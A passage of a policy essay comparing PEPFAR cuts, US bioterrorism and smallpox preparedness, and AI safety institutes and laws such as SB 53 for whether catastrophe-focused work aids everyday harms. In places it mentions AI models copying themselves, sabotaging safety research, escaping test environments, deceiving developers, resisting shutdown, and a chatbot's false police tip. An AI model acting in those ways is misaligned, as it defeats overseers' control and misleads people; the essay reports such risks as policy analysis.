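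Only 23 percent of PEPFAR's direct partners replied to the survey. Local charities, which the cuts hit hardest, were over-represented, so the percentages may overstate the damage. The survey's count of closures is probably too low, because most partners didn't answer and organisations that had shut down were hard to reach.

### Did other care suffer?

The clearest measured harm outside HIV care is to tuberculosis services. Of 51 organisations in the amfAR survey that had provided them, 57 percent reduced or stopped them at least temporarily, and 22 percent ended them permanently. amfAR suggests that tuberculosis services may have been more exposed to cuts because officials gave priority to continuing HIV treatment. But PEPFAR paid for some of this care directly, so losing it is more like losing a small part of the programme than losing a side benefit.

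Disruptions to HIV funding are more likely to have harmed other patients through laboratories. aidsmap's *Counting the costs of global HIV funding disruptions* (2026) describes a survey of clinics and HIV programmes in 32 countries, in which 34 percent of respondents reported disrupted laboratory services. If patients without HIV used the same laboratories, as they did in Tanzania, some of them probably waited longer for results or got none.

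The lost workers had also treated people with other illnesses. Gaumer and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which clinicians whom PEPFAR paid for HIV work spent 30 to 40 percent of their time on general care. If that were true of all 62,541 lost workers, general care would have lost the equivalent of about 19,000 to 25,000 full-time staff. The real number is surely smaller, because many of those workers were not clinicians, and some probably found other jobs in health care.

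More reports describe harm to vaccination and maternity care than show that PEPFAR's withdrawal caused it. Physicians for Human Rights (2025) found shortages of routine childhood vaccines, as well as HIV drugs, in all ten Kenyan counties it surveyed. The vaccine shortages are consistent with the spillover that PEPFAR's defenders had predicted, but they could also have come from other cuts, because the United States had funded vaccination, malaria and tuberculosis programmes in Kenya directly and withdrew much of that money at the same time.

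*Immediate Impact of External Funding Withdrawal on Kenya's Health Sector* (2025), from CEMA, a research centre at the University of Nairobi, estimates that foreign funding for health in Kenya fell from 126 billion shillings to 54 billion in a single year. Donors other than the United States were also cutting back, so a clinic that ran out of measles vaccine might have lost it because of cuts to PEPFAR, to another American programme or at Gavi.

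*Global Aid Cuts and Local Health Consequences in Nakivale Refugee Settlement, Uganda* has the same problem, but its interviews at least show how harm can spread. Health workers said that HIV and tuberculosis services were among the worst affected and that whole departments had closed. Outpatient and maternity departments took on some of their patients and so had more work. Maternal care and vaccination shrank too. Meanwhile, the World Food Programme cut food for malnourished children, so the interviews can't show how much of the damage to children's health came from the loss of HIV money.

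Some evidence suggests that antenatal care held up. The Center for Global Development reports that the number of pregnant women at PEPFAR-supported antenatal clinics who knew their HIV status fell by about 6 percent in early 2025 and then recovered. A woman has to attend a clinic to be counted, so attendance probably did not collapse. The data are unverified, though, and they don't show how well the clinics treated anything besides HIV.

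Forecasts of deaths can't fill this gap. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* projects up to 8 million additional deaths by 2030 from HIV, tuberculosis and problems in family planning and maternal and child health. The researchers assumed that services would shrink in direct proportion to American funding instead of measuring the loss, so the forecast can't be evidence of spillover, though it may be a reasonable warning for governments.

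The consequences may also take longer than a year to appear, because a laboratory can keep running until its machines need repair, and nurses keep their training after a donor leaves. Much depends on whether governments take over the staff. PEPFAR supported more than 41,000 workers in Kenya in 2024, and CEMA estimates that employing them all at government rates would cost 47.8 billion shillings a year, almost as much as all the foreign health funding Kenya has left. Of the 48 organisations in the amfAR survey that had raised new money, only seven had received more from the government of the country where they worked.

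Think Global Health reports that the State Department plans to end all HIV aid to South Africa by early 2027. CHAI says that aid is projected to fall by 42 to 97 percent by 2030 under American agreements with 11 countries. If these cuts happen at different times in different countries, researchers could compare vaccination before and after each one. Clinics would have to keep recording vaccinations, though, and in KwaZulu-Natal many of the people who lost their jobs were record-keepers.

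### An earlier withdrawal

A smaller, earlier withdrawal is in some ways a better test, because PEPFAR left particular places while other aid continued. From 2015 it moved money towards the areas with the most HIV, so in Uganda it ended support for outreach, training, supervision and staff incentives at about 730 health facilities.

For *Impact of the PEPFAR geographic pivot on HIV & non‐HIV health services*, Wilhelm, Paina and colleagues surveyed 262 Ugandan facilities in 2017 and compared those that had lost PEPFAR support with those that had kept it. Those that had lost it were significantly more likely to report that workers had been let go and that supervisors visited less often. These losses could easily affect patients with other illnesses, although a facility can lose a supervisor's visits without treating fewer people. PEPFAR also chose to leave places with little HIV or few HIV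 patients, which probably had less to lose than the clinics it abandoned in 2025.

In Kenya, PEPFAR withdrew from seven north-eastern counties that had only 1 percent of the country's HIV burden. According to *Effects of transition on HIV and non-HIV services and health systems*, many of PEPFAR's partners in Kenya had also been supporting care for mothers and young children. When such a partner leaves, a pregnant woman without HIV can lose help she was getting directly from an HIV programme.

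Researchers who interviewed health workers and patients in Uganda wrote in Medical Xpress (2021) that many effects of these withdrawals were negative, but that some clinics had begun to combine HIV testing and childhood vaccination in the same outreach visits. A few districts also found their own money for expenses such as fuel to take samples to HIV laboratories. The combined visits avoided separate trips for each disease, but PEPFAR could have paid for such visits before it withdrew.

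## What happened when health agencies prepared for a rare catastrophe?

Programmes that prepare for biological attacks and pandemics resemble work on catastrophic AI risk more closely than PEPFAR does. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) calls bioterrorist attacks "low-likelihood, high-consequence" events and warns that people who prepare for one can expect criticism if it never happens.

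Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. Congress then raised federal funding for state and local public health agencies from $67 million in 2001 to $940 million in 2002, according to Trust for America's Health's *Ready or Not?* (2003). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, distributed the money for planning, disease surveillance, laboratories, communications and training, all of which can also help against ordinary infections.

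### What the first grants bought

The early results of bioterrorism preparedness were mostly good. *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?*, from the Center for Studying Health System Change, describes visits to 12 communities, starting in autumn 2002. Public health agencies there had become stronger and worked better with other organisations. The preparedness work did modest harm, mainly by diverting some staff and delaying a few programmes.

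For *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States*, Markowitz and Rosner (2004) interviewed officials and legislators across the country. Colorado had hired 14 epidemiologists, Virginia was filling 138 new posts, and Texas had hired 32 people for its regional health offices. Texas's state epidemiologist, Dennis Perrotta, said the new staff also worked on other public health problems, and that the state had become much better at responding to West Nile virus and SARS. Ohio trained hospital staff to recognise the signs of a biological attack. The training also made them more aware that the law required them to report infectious diseases, a duty many had ignored.

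Laboratories benefited too. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, many of the roughly 2,000 in the United States bought equipment, hired staff and began identifying strains of microbes by their genes. The CDC also expanded its systems for tracing food poisoning.

The officials who praised the grants had received them, and nobody measured how many infections the new staff prevented. But an epidemiologist who works on West Nile virus adds to general capacity, even if a bioterrorism grant pays her salary.

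The grants also kept some people in public service. Ohio cut health staff because of a budget crisis, then rehired some of them with bioterrorism money. For a similar reason, Kentucky moved doctors from maternal and child health to bioterrorism, which kept them in the health department but left them less time for mothers and children.

Before September 2001, New Jersey officials had hoped for money to treat 40,000 people for addiction. George DiFerdinando, the state's deputy health commissioner, said that nobody listened to the idea afterwards.

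Preparing for a bioterrorist attack did not automatically prepare a state for natural epidemics. By December 2003, all 50 states and Washington, D.C. had a bioterrorism plan, but Trust for America's Health counted only 13 with a plan for pandemic influenza, which had struck three times in the twentieth century.

### The smallpox campaign

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed outside laboratories. His administration feared that terrorists or a hostile government might have the virus, though it said no attack was imminent. If there was an outbreak, the vaccinated workers would investigate it, care for patients and vaccinate the public.

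The CDC planned to vaccinate 500,000 health workers in the 30 days from 24 January 2003, then up to 10 million other health and emergency workers, according to *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Four doctors in Connecticut received the vaccine on the first day. After ten weeks, 31,297 people had been vaccinated, about 6 percent of the first target, and the total was still below 40,000 at the end of 2004.

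The target had a weak basis. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. That October they raised the figure to 500,000 by assuming that each of about 5,100 hospitals would vaccinate roughly 100 workers. Their chairman called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*. The CDC later said that 50,000 might be enough, but the campaign did not reach that number either.

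Health workers had good reasons to hesitate. In the 1960s, between 14 and 52 of every million people vaccinated for the first time had serious, possibly life-threatening reactions, and one or two died. At those rates, vaccinating 500,000 people would cause 7 to 26 serious reactions and perhaps one death. Nobody could tell the volunteers how likely an attack was, and at first the programme had no fund to compensate anyone the vaccine injured. Hundreds of hospitals declined to take part.

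The CDC's director put the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 per person. Associations of state and local health officials, which counted everything from planning to follow-up, estimated averages of $265 and $204. Vaccinating 500,000 people would cost $6.5 million by the director's estimate and more than $100 million by either association's. Low turnout reduced the actual cost, but agencies had to plan for many more people than came.

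At first the CDC offered no new money for this and told states to use their existing bioterrorism grants. But by March 2003 the states had committed about 93 percent of that money to other work, so they had to take money and staff from something else.

### What local agencies put off

The National Association of County and City Health Officials surveyed local agencies in early 2003. Of the 539 that answered the question, 79 percent said smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism, according to *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003). About half said bioterrorism work in general had taken resources from their other health services, while a third said it had helped those services, mainly through better relations with other organisations in their communities.

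The association also gave lower figures. Infection Control Today's *NACCHO Official Says Unfunded Smallpox Vaccination Program Hurts Readiness* reports harm to other bioterrorism work at 58 percent of 718 agencies, and to other health programmes at 35 percent. These figures are probably based on the same answers, but with agencies that skipped the question included in the total, since 79 percent of 539 agencies is about 426, or 59 percent of 718.

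The survey didn't measure how badly each agency was harmed, and the association was asking Congress for more money at the time. But other accounts name the services that agencies cut. The Institute of Medicine lists delayed childhood vaccinations, cancelled family planning clinics and cuts to tobacco control. California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Impact of Smallpox Vaccination Plan on Public Health* adds children's dental examinations and tuberculosis screening. In Tennessee, projects against tuberculosis and syphilis had to redirect staff because the bioterrorism money had gone to equipment and infrastructure.

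The smallpox work also displaced some preparation for other catastrophes. County officials in Washington state shelved their plans for an anthrax attack to meet the smallpox targets, CBS News reported, while a spokesman for Maryland's health department saw no discernible effect on daily work. Similarly, an AI programme aimed at a single catastrophe, such as biological misuse, could take staff from work on loss of control as well as fraud.

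The Institute of Medicine committee that advised the CDC throughout the campaign concluded that planners had not properly analysed how much the work would take away from other services, and that the government had never fully explained the public health case for the programme. No one had systematically assessed whether the country was better prepared even for smallpox, the campaign's own target.

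The committee did find that health agencies, doctors and police communicated much better, and that clinicians had probably become better at diagnosing illnesses that cause rashes. These improvements could have helped when monkeypox, a relative of smallpox, broke out in the United States in mid-2003. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, said that preparing for bioterrorism could also help with natural outbreaks, though he was defending his own department's programme.

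Some of these benefits did not require vaccinating anybody in advance. Virginia Commonwealth University's hospitals chose not to vaccinate their staff, but adapted their buildings to treat smallpox patients, trained staff in diagnosis and infection control, and planned how to vaccinate quickly if a case appeared. The Institute of Medicine praised this as good preparation. It was probably also more useful for everyday care than vaccination, because infection control works against many diseases, while the vaccine protects only against smallpox and its close relatives.

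### Did states cut their own spending?

Thirty-two states and Washington, D.C., cut their public health budgets between the 2002 and 2003 fiscal years, most of them by 10 percent or less, according to Trust for America's Health. One county in northern Colorado received $100,000 for preparedness in 2002 but lost $700,000 to state cuts. The next summer, more than 500 of its residents caught West Nile virus, and a lack of resources delayed the county's response.

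The states were also in a severe budget crisis, which could explain what looks like displacement. They faced combined deficits of $49.1 billion when they drew up their 2003 budgets, and a further $17.5 billion shortfall emerged during the year. Kentucky's governor cut every department by 10 percent, so nothing there suggests that public health suffered because federal money had arrived.

More direct evidence comes from Wisconsin, where John Chapin, a senior official in the state health department, told Markowitz and Rosner that legislators thought they could spend less on public health because "the feds were doing it". Chapin opposed the cuts, so he may have described their reasoning unfairly. The state's public health budget was $250 million, and it received about $20 million in federal money, so even if legislators had cut a dollar for every federal dollar, the budget would have fallen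 by only 8 percent.

The CDC didn't check whether states were replacing their own spending with federal money, according to CBS News' *Bioterror Prep Gets Short Shrift*. Federal auditors later checked some states. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the State of Massachusetts' Costs and Reporting of Funds* found no evidence that Massachusetts had done this, and the office's *Audit of Costs and Reporting of Funds* reached the same conclusion for North Carolina.

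Yet Massachusetts had cut its public health budget by 23 percent in a single year. For example, the state reduced its spending on AIDS prevention and counselling from $51 million to $32 million over two years. Bioterrorism grants did not pay for that service, so an auditor would still find that federal money had not replaced state money. An audit also can't show whether legislators would have protected public health better if no federal money had come.

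Even the size of the cuts is uncertain. Trust for America's Health lists Ohio among the 18 states that maintained or increased their spending, while an Ohio official told Markowitz and Rosner that the health department's budget had fallen by 21 to 25 percent. The two accounts may cover different years or different parts of the budget. The recession probably explains most of the cuts, and federal grants may have made some of them easier. A better test would be to check whether states cut public health more than their other departments, and whether the gap was wider where federal grants per resident were larger.

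Federal preparedness funding for state and local agencies also shrank, falling 38 percent after inflation from its 2005 level over the following years, according to Health Data Management's *Budget Cuts Imperil Public Health Networks, Programs*. *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments* (Donovan, Markiewicz and Horney, 2014) describes how North Carolina merged seven regional preparedness teams into four offices in 2011 and reduced its field staff.

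The lack of a visible result may have made the money harder to defend. More than five years after the attacks, the government could not show how $5 billion in grants had improved readiness for bioterrorism or pandemic flu, according to Claims Journal's *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007). The grants may still have helped, but the CDC had struggled to work out how to measure readiness, and it is hard to see what the agency could have counted without an attack.

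### Health security, health systems and the Pandemic Fund

Health writers call protection against epidemics and biological attacks "health security", and often debate whether it needs separate funding from ordinary health systems. In principle, the two overlap heavily. An Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that smallpox and other emergencies both require trained workers, disease surveillance, laboratories, information technology, legal powers and communication networks. CDC guidance asked states to plan for smallpox together with other threats, but the committee found that this integration was lacking in practice, partly because of the intense emphasis on vaccination.

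The same disagreement arose over the Pandemic Fund, which is hosted by the World Bank and pays for pandemic preparation. Up to 13 organisations can carry out the work it funds. Many people wanted the money to go through the Global Fund, which already buys drugs and supports services for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in many countries. Nigeria's use of polio staff against Ebola suggests why an existing disease programme might be a good choice.

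The Center for Global Development's *Is the New Pandemic Fund Where Vertical Can Finally Meet Horizontal?* argues against relying on the Global Fund for pandemic preparedness. It grants that such agencies are good at buying health products in bulk. But it argues that preparing for pandemics is a government's job, and notes that the share of the Global Fund's payments going to governments fell from 80 percent in 2003 to 40 percent in 2021. The post favours development banks, which lend to governments and have long supported general health systems. It also says governments, rather than donors, should pay recurring costs such as wages.

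Governments' falling share of the money is a fair reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the Global Fund prepares countries badly. The Fund's total payments grew greatly after 2003, so governments could have received more money even as their share halved. A charity's laboratory may detect a new virus as well as a ministry's would. The stronger reason for concern is that a government can't rely on a charity's laboratory after the donor leaves.

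The post also suggests that an agency built to fight three diseases that kill people every day might neglect pandemic preparation, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about targeted programmes. An AI regulator with a long queue of fraud complaints could neglect catastrophic risk in the same way.

### What made preparation useful every day

After the anthrax letters, DiFerdinando and New Jersey's state epidemiologist, Eddy Bresnitz, concluded that a sound system for reporting common infections was the most important thing to have. Doctors notice most outbreaks before any surveillance system does, and those who use the reporting system regularly know whom to call. Chapin also stressed daily use, saying that "if you're not using things every day, you are wasting" them.

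It also helped when agencies were free to decide how to use the money. Rice Leach, Kentucky's public health commissioner, praised the CDC for letting states spend other grants on the anthrax emergency without strict accounting. The smallpox campaign instead gave states a vaccination target, so they had reason to put vaccination ahead of work nobody was counting. CDC officials later said the programme was "not about a number", but by then many agencies had moved their staff.

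Short deadlines made the staffing problem worse. States had less than three weeks to write their smallpox plans and less than two months after that to prepare. No state can train an epidemiologist in two months, so the campaign had to use people who already had other work. The earlier grants gave states more time to recruit, although some, such as Kansas, struggled to find anyone willing to come.

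However, some emergency tasks have no everyday equivalent. The federal government kept 50-ton packages of drugs and medical supplies ready to send to any state after an attack, and each state needed enough staff to unpack and distribute them. By late 2003, only Florida and Illinois were fully ready to do this, according to Trust for America's Health. Ordinary clinic work gives little practice in supplying a whole state within days, so staff have to rehearse it separately. Staff would probably also need separate practice in regaining control of an AI system that resists being shut down, because handling fraud complaints wouldn't teach them how.

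## Have laws and public bodies created for catastrophic AI risk helped with everyday harms?

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, and asked it to study everyday harms as well as catastrophes. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

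The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four subjects for the first tests: AI's potential to help criminals and weapon-makers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included psychological harm, invasions of privacy and systemic discrimination. The paper also suggested that the institute could help set up a way for the public to report harm from AI systems, which would have been useful against almost any kind of danger. The institute could test a model and publish the results, but it was not a regulator and had no power to keep the model off the market.

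### What Britain dropped and what it added

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which was to work with the Home Office to study crimes including fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The change therefore ended its focus on bias, an everyday harm, but gave it more work on two others.

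In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. His department dealt with bias elsewhere, he wrote, for example through a competition for ways to make AI fairer. His account of the remit conflicts with the founding paper, which lists discrimination among the first subjects for testing. But he may have been right about the work the institute did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from before the renaming, and none of the titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. The institute may have done such work without posting about it, but the government seems to have dropped a commitment to work on bias and little existing work.

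Losing the promise could still matter. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the new partnership with a defence laboratory because the most advanced models have security flaws that could make military use dangerous.

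Since the renaming, the institute has published tests of whether models can copy themselves, sabotage safety research or break out of a test environment. Fortune's (2025) report that the institute also no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running amok therefore turned out to be wrong. Of the 72 posts on the institute's list from the renaming to late October 2026, about ten deal mainly with everyday harms or ordinary use, such as fraud, flattery by chatbots and voters who ask AI about politics. Most of the others concern cyberattacks, loss of control or methods of testing.

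### Fraud, child abuse images and emotional reliance

The UK AI Security Institute has adapted a method it used to study catastrophic risks to test for everyday fraud. It had been using "long-form tasks" to test whether a model could write workable instructions for risky biology procedures. For *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, it wrote similar tasks about romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Each scenario had three versions, in which the criminal was a person with no technical skill, a person with plenty, or an organised group. Law-enforcement experts helped to write the scoring rules, and the institute ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 models.

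In 88.5 percent of the tests, the answer was of little direct use to a fraudster. Between 5 and 7 percent of answers looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of these came from publicly downloadable models with weakened or removed safeguards. Larger and newer models were no more helpful to criminals than smaller and older ones. These results suggest that regulators could usefully watch who strips safeguards from models and where people download the altered versions. They are less reassuring about fraud itself, since a criminal can choose an unprotected model. The tests also covered only text, while many scams now use cloned voices or fake video.

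The institute helped to shape a change to the law on child abuse images. Creating such an image is a crime in Britain whatever the reason, so developers could not legally test whether their models would produce one. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests under strict conditions (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The institute agreed to work with the Home Office on those conditions. That December it and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, published a list of precautions for developers and for websites that host models (UK AI Security Institute, *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

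The precautions are voluntary. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the testing but calls for a legal duty to build child protection into AI products from the start. The foundation works to stop the spread of child sexual abuse images and is one of the bodies that expect to do the testing.

The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how far people rely on chatbots for company. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33 percent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 percent did so every day. Researchers also monitored an online community for users of one companion app during outages. In one outage, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average, and many people described anxiety, depression or lost sleep. People who join such a community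 are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so their posts can't show how common dependence is.

Psychological harm was on the list of subjects in 2023, and the institute still studies it. Discrimination is the subject that disappeared.

### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, after an executive order by President Biden in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In March 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners had removed references to AI safety and fairness and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

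On 3 June 2025 the government turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that CAISI would pay more attention to AI's commercial promise but continue to test systems for weaknesses. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, describes the core mission as unchanged.

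That core was national security. In 2024 the American institute formed a taskforce to test models for such risks, with experts from six parts of the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists them as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. None of the six mainly protects consumers or enforces civil rights. The taskforce continued after the institute changed its name to CAISI, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies. CAISI and the British institute have jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But CAISI does not seem to have published anything like the British work on scams, child abuse images or emotional reliance.

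A change of government explains the American cuts well but the British ones less well, because Labour had already been in office for seven months. The renaming came days after a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against regulating AI too heavily and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The British announcement also promised economic growth and included a new agreement with Anthropic. Kyle's department probably wanted to please both the US government and the AI industry.

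Fear of catastrophe does not seem to have pushed out the work on bias. If it had, both governments should have said more about losing control of AI, and the American government would hardly have removed the word "safety". Both governments did, however, dislike official judgements about bias. The institutes' mixed remits made it easier to narrow their work. A minister could drop discrimination with a press release, without closing an office or repealing a law, because the security work still gave the institutes a reason to exist.

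### What the laws count as harm

California's legislature passed SB 53, on catastrophic AI risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same month of 2025. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with an enormous amount of computing. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

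This definition leaves out most everyday harms. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 400 deaths, each after a separate conversation, they would not count as a catastrophe under the law, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. The Dutch benefits scandal would not count either, because the tax authority's risk profiling did not use a frontier model. The definition also omits discrimination, however many people suffer it.

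SB 243 covers some of what SB 53 omits. Operators of companion chatbots must have, and publish, a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by an operator's violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million.

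New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature replaced the original threshold with wording largely taken from California's law. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. It adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this audit as a first for a state law.

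A law about the most capable models can cover more than catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it defines to include harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". A model that discriminated on a large scale could plausibly qualify, but the code of practice that companies follow concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

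### Incident reports, whistleblowers and audits

A power created to address catastrophic risk could also help with other harms if officials are allowed to use it more widely. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. The California office must also accept such reports from the public. A state agency therefore now has staff and a procedure for receiving reports about AI, which is much of what a general reporting office would need.

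But the law limits which incidents developers must report. The harm does not have to be catastrophic, since one injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model or a model is stolen. A model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk also counts. Anthropic would probably not have had to report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip injured nobody and deceived the police rather than Anthropic. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count either, because the chatbot would have been working as its operator intended.

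From July 2027, SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A company that also makes a frontier model will therefore report to two offices on two schedules, and neither law requires the offices to compare what they receive. Health ministries have had the same problem with aid programmes that each brought their own forms. California could fix it cheaply by having one office receive both reports and pass them on.

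The public will learn little about particular cases from the reports sent to the emergency office. SB 53 exempts these reports from requests under the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous summaries. This protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it keeps the reports out of public incident databases.

The whistleblower protection in SB 53 is also narrow. It mainly covers employees who handle critical safety incidents, and it protects them when they report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. It doesn't protect an engineer who reports that a hiring tool rejects older applicants. She may not need it, because age discrimination is illegal and California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that no law yet forbids. Its requirement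 that large developers set up an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns could help more with everyday harms, because a company can easily accept other complaints through the same channel.

Illinois's audits could do more for everyday harms, though indirectly. Few firms can inspect a frontier developer, and a legal requirement for yearly audits would give some firms a reason to hire and train people who can. Those people could later audit a bank's lending model. But if there are only a few auditors in 2028, the developers may hire them away from that work.

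New York has probably done the most to place work on catastrophic AI risk near existing work on everyday harms. The amended RAISE Act creates an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In 2024 the department told insurers how to avoid unfair discrimination when they use AI to set prices. If the new office's technical staff can advise the department's insurance examiners, a law about catastrophic risk will have built general safety capacity. It is too early to know whether this will happen, because the office's main duties begin in January.

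SB 53 also sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on AI that is safe, ethical and equitable. This measure has no direct connection to catastrophe, and university researchers who study bias could use the cluster, as could those who study deceptive models. But this part of the law depends on separate funding, and the plan will not add any research capacity until the state buys the computers.

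### What happened to laws on everyday harms

Critics could point out that laws on catastrophe have advanced while some of the most ambitious laws on discrimination have stalled. Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI in 2024. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as jobs, housing and lending to take reasonable care to prevent "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law relies more on telling people that a computer helped decide their case and letting them ask for a human review.

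The EU has also delayed its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applicants or assesses benefit claims. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

The table shows the main laws of each kind in the places that have led on AI regulation.

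| | Catastrophic risk | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | SB 243 on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Ban on AI therapy since August 2025; ban on discriminatory AI in employment since January 2026 |
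| Colorado | None comparable | AI Act of 2024, postponed and then replaced |
| European Union | Duties for the most capable models since August 2025 | Duties for high-risk systems, postponed to December 2027 or later |

The three states with laws on catastrophic AI risk also have new laws on everyday harms, while Colorado, which weakened its everyday-harms law the most, never passed a law on catastrophic risk. If attention to catastrophic risk were crowding out everyday rules, we would expect something closer to the opposite. The comparison is weak evidence that catastrophic-risk laws help with everyday harms, because states whose legislators care about AI will tend to pass both kinds. But it is evidence against the idea that a legislature has to choose between them.

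A law's chances seem to depend more on how demanding it is than on which harm it addresses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor of SB 53 that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. In October 2025 he vetoed two bills on everyday harms, one to restrict the use of algorithms in managing workers and one to keep children away from many companion chatbots. The laws he signed mostly require companies to publish plans, give warnings and report. This pattern suggests that a law on catastrophic risk as demanding as Colorado's original law would also have struggled.

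The number of businesses affected matters as well. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of very large companies. Colorado's law would have reached ordinary employers, landlords and banks, and many of them lobbied against it. The state's governor signed it with public misgivings, worried that it would drive technology companies to other states. European companies raised a similar concern about competing with America and China. In 2025, dozens of their chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but got it only for high-risk systems. The EU also paused those rules because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

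Industry fights laws on catastrophic risk as well as laws on everyday harms. A political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses companies of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while trying to weaken or block safeguards. In the letter it criticises, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others ask governments to spend more on protecting hospitals and water systems. Government spending costs the companies nothing, so they can support it sincerely and still oppose rules that would bind them.

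### The fight over a federal ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It would have blocked Colorado's rules on discrimination, state laws on chatbots and any state law on catastrophic risk. Attorneys general and state legislators from both parties objected, as did unions, child-safety groups and organisations that work mainly on catastrophic AI risk. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

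This is the best example so far of people concerned with different AI harms winning something together. Many senators were also defending the powers of their states, so the size of the vote is weak evidence of the alliance's strength. It is also easier to agree to stop a bill than to write one, because nobody has to decide which harm should get the money or the inspectors.

Companies and their supporters kept pushing for deregulation. The consumer group Public Citizen was still arguing against it that September in a statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025). In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's law on discrimination by name, but said that the national law he wanted should not override state rules on child safety.

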